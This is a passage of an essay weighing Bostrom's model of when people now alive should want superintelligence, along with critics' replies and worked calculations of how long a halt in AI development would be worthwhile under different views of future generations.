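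Barnett cited Yudkowsky, Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom as thinkers who had contemplated very long delays. A reader replied that only Yudkowsky was loudly calling for a pause in public. Yudkowsky's TIME article doesn't mention later generations, so the best-known demand for a halt and the best-known distant-future argument came from different people.

### Bostrom's model for people already alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 working paper, Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence if they want long and good lives, leaving future generations aside. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have used, and instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

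He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

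The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

The choice is more realistic if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and that people keep dying at a constant rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

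| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader who recalculated the table found that his formula gives 31.4.)

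The best wait is short when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves nothing, waiting only lets more people die, and if it works quickly, the danger is soon small. Bostrom adds that valuing later years less usually lengthens the wait, as does being averse to risking one's life, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it.

Bostrom also argues that safety research would go fastest once researchers could study a finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. MIRI's treaty would instead stop development long before anyone had such a system. Bostrom's plan depends on people being able to contain a dangerous system while they study it and to resist the temptation to use it.

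The copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, but the copy he posted for discussion on the forum LessWrong calls this only "plausible".

One reason to doubt the model is that it overstates the harm of short waits. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years to live on average, which means that 2.5% of them, or about 200 million people, die each year. Bostrom's own daily figure comes to only 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year wait.

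In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting for a safer one. He rejects the view that death before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If that view were right, the best wait would be significantly longer, because an early launch would endanger children while offering old people little. He argues that people find extra years in old age unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

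Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including military exemptions, secret projects and a temporary moratorium that never ends. A supporter of a pause replied that several of these describe a pause that failed, and that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. The comparison with nuclear material is fair while frontier training needs huge data centres, but less fair if such training ever becomes possible on home computers.

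### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves that concern out. He is 58, and also fears that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. He criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. This criticism applies to the comparison with surgery, since surgeons ordinarily need their patients' permission.

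In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, who have less time left. In the paper he guesses that the two concerns roughly cancel out. That isn't obvious, because many grandparents would refuse a treatment that put their grandchildren's lives at risk.

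Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it made no sense to base public decisions on a view that ignores future people. He argued that, on such a view, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He was also confident that nearly all politicians would be appalled by a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody dies early in that world, so the politicians would have to be reacting to the loss of later generations.

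Another commenter doubted that this concern is strong, citing falling birth rates and the finding by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless prompted. Bostrom added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations. None of this contradicts Habryka, since people can care about later generations without giving them nearly as much weight as longtermists do.

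Even a little of that concern makes the wait much longer. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

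The same critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets his risk figure stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then also be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain to give the remaining 3% very long lives. Most people would find that monstrous, yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse for anyone who gives weight to future generations, because 3% of humanity could rebuild. This is close to Parfit's comparison. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

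### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Adding up expected deaths, as with the nuclear risk in Yudkowsky's treaty, gives a rough test of how long a halt should last. This example uses round numbers and isn't Bostrom's. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent about 60 million deaths a year. For the eight billion people now alive, each year of delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion) to be worthwhile.

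Suppose also that the risk starts at 20% and that each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year removes 2 percentage points, which is more than enough to justify the delay. The tenth removes 0.78 points, which is still enough, but the eleventh removes 0.70, which is not. Someone who counts only living people should therefore support a halt of ten years but no longer, even though a 7% chance that AI would kill everyone would remain.

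| Who counts | Cut in risk needed for each year of delay | Best length of halt in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | 0.75 points | 10 years |
| Living people and 16 billion born later | 0.25 points | 20 years |
| Living people and 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | 0.0000006 points | About 140 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay for the same starting risk and rate of progress is eight months, largely because the assumed death rate is more than three times as high. The ten years would become 16 if superintelligence would prevent only half of the 60 million deaths, or 25 if the risk started at Yudkowsky's 95%. Those 25 years are much shorter than the 125 calculated earlier for MIRI's ban, because 25 years is when another year of waiting stops being worthwhile, whereas 125 years is how long a completely successful halt could last before it caused more deaths than it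 prevented.

So people who care only about the living can have good reason to want a halt, but the same concern eventually gives them a reason to end it. If they also care about the next few generations, the halt they favor would be longer but still temporary. In this example, only concern for people in the distant future could justify a halt of more than a century.

They could also count against a halt, as Barnett feared. Suppose that a ten-year halt had some chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent ban would deprive humanity of nearly all of its long-run future. In the example, ten years of research reduce extinction risk by 13 percentage points. A longtermist should therefore support the halt if they put the chance of a permanent ban at 1%, but oppose it if they put the chance at 15%.
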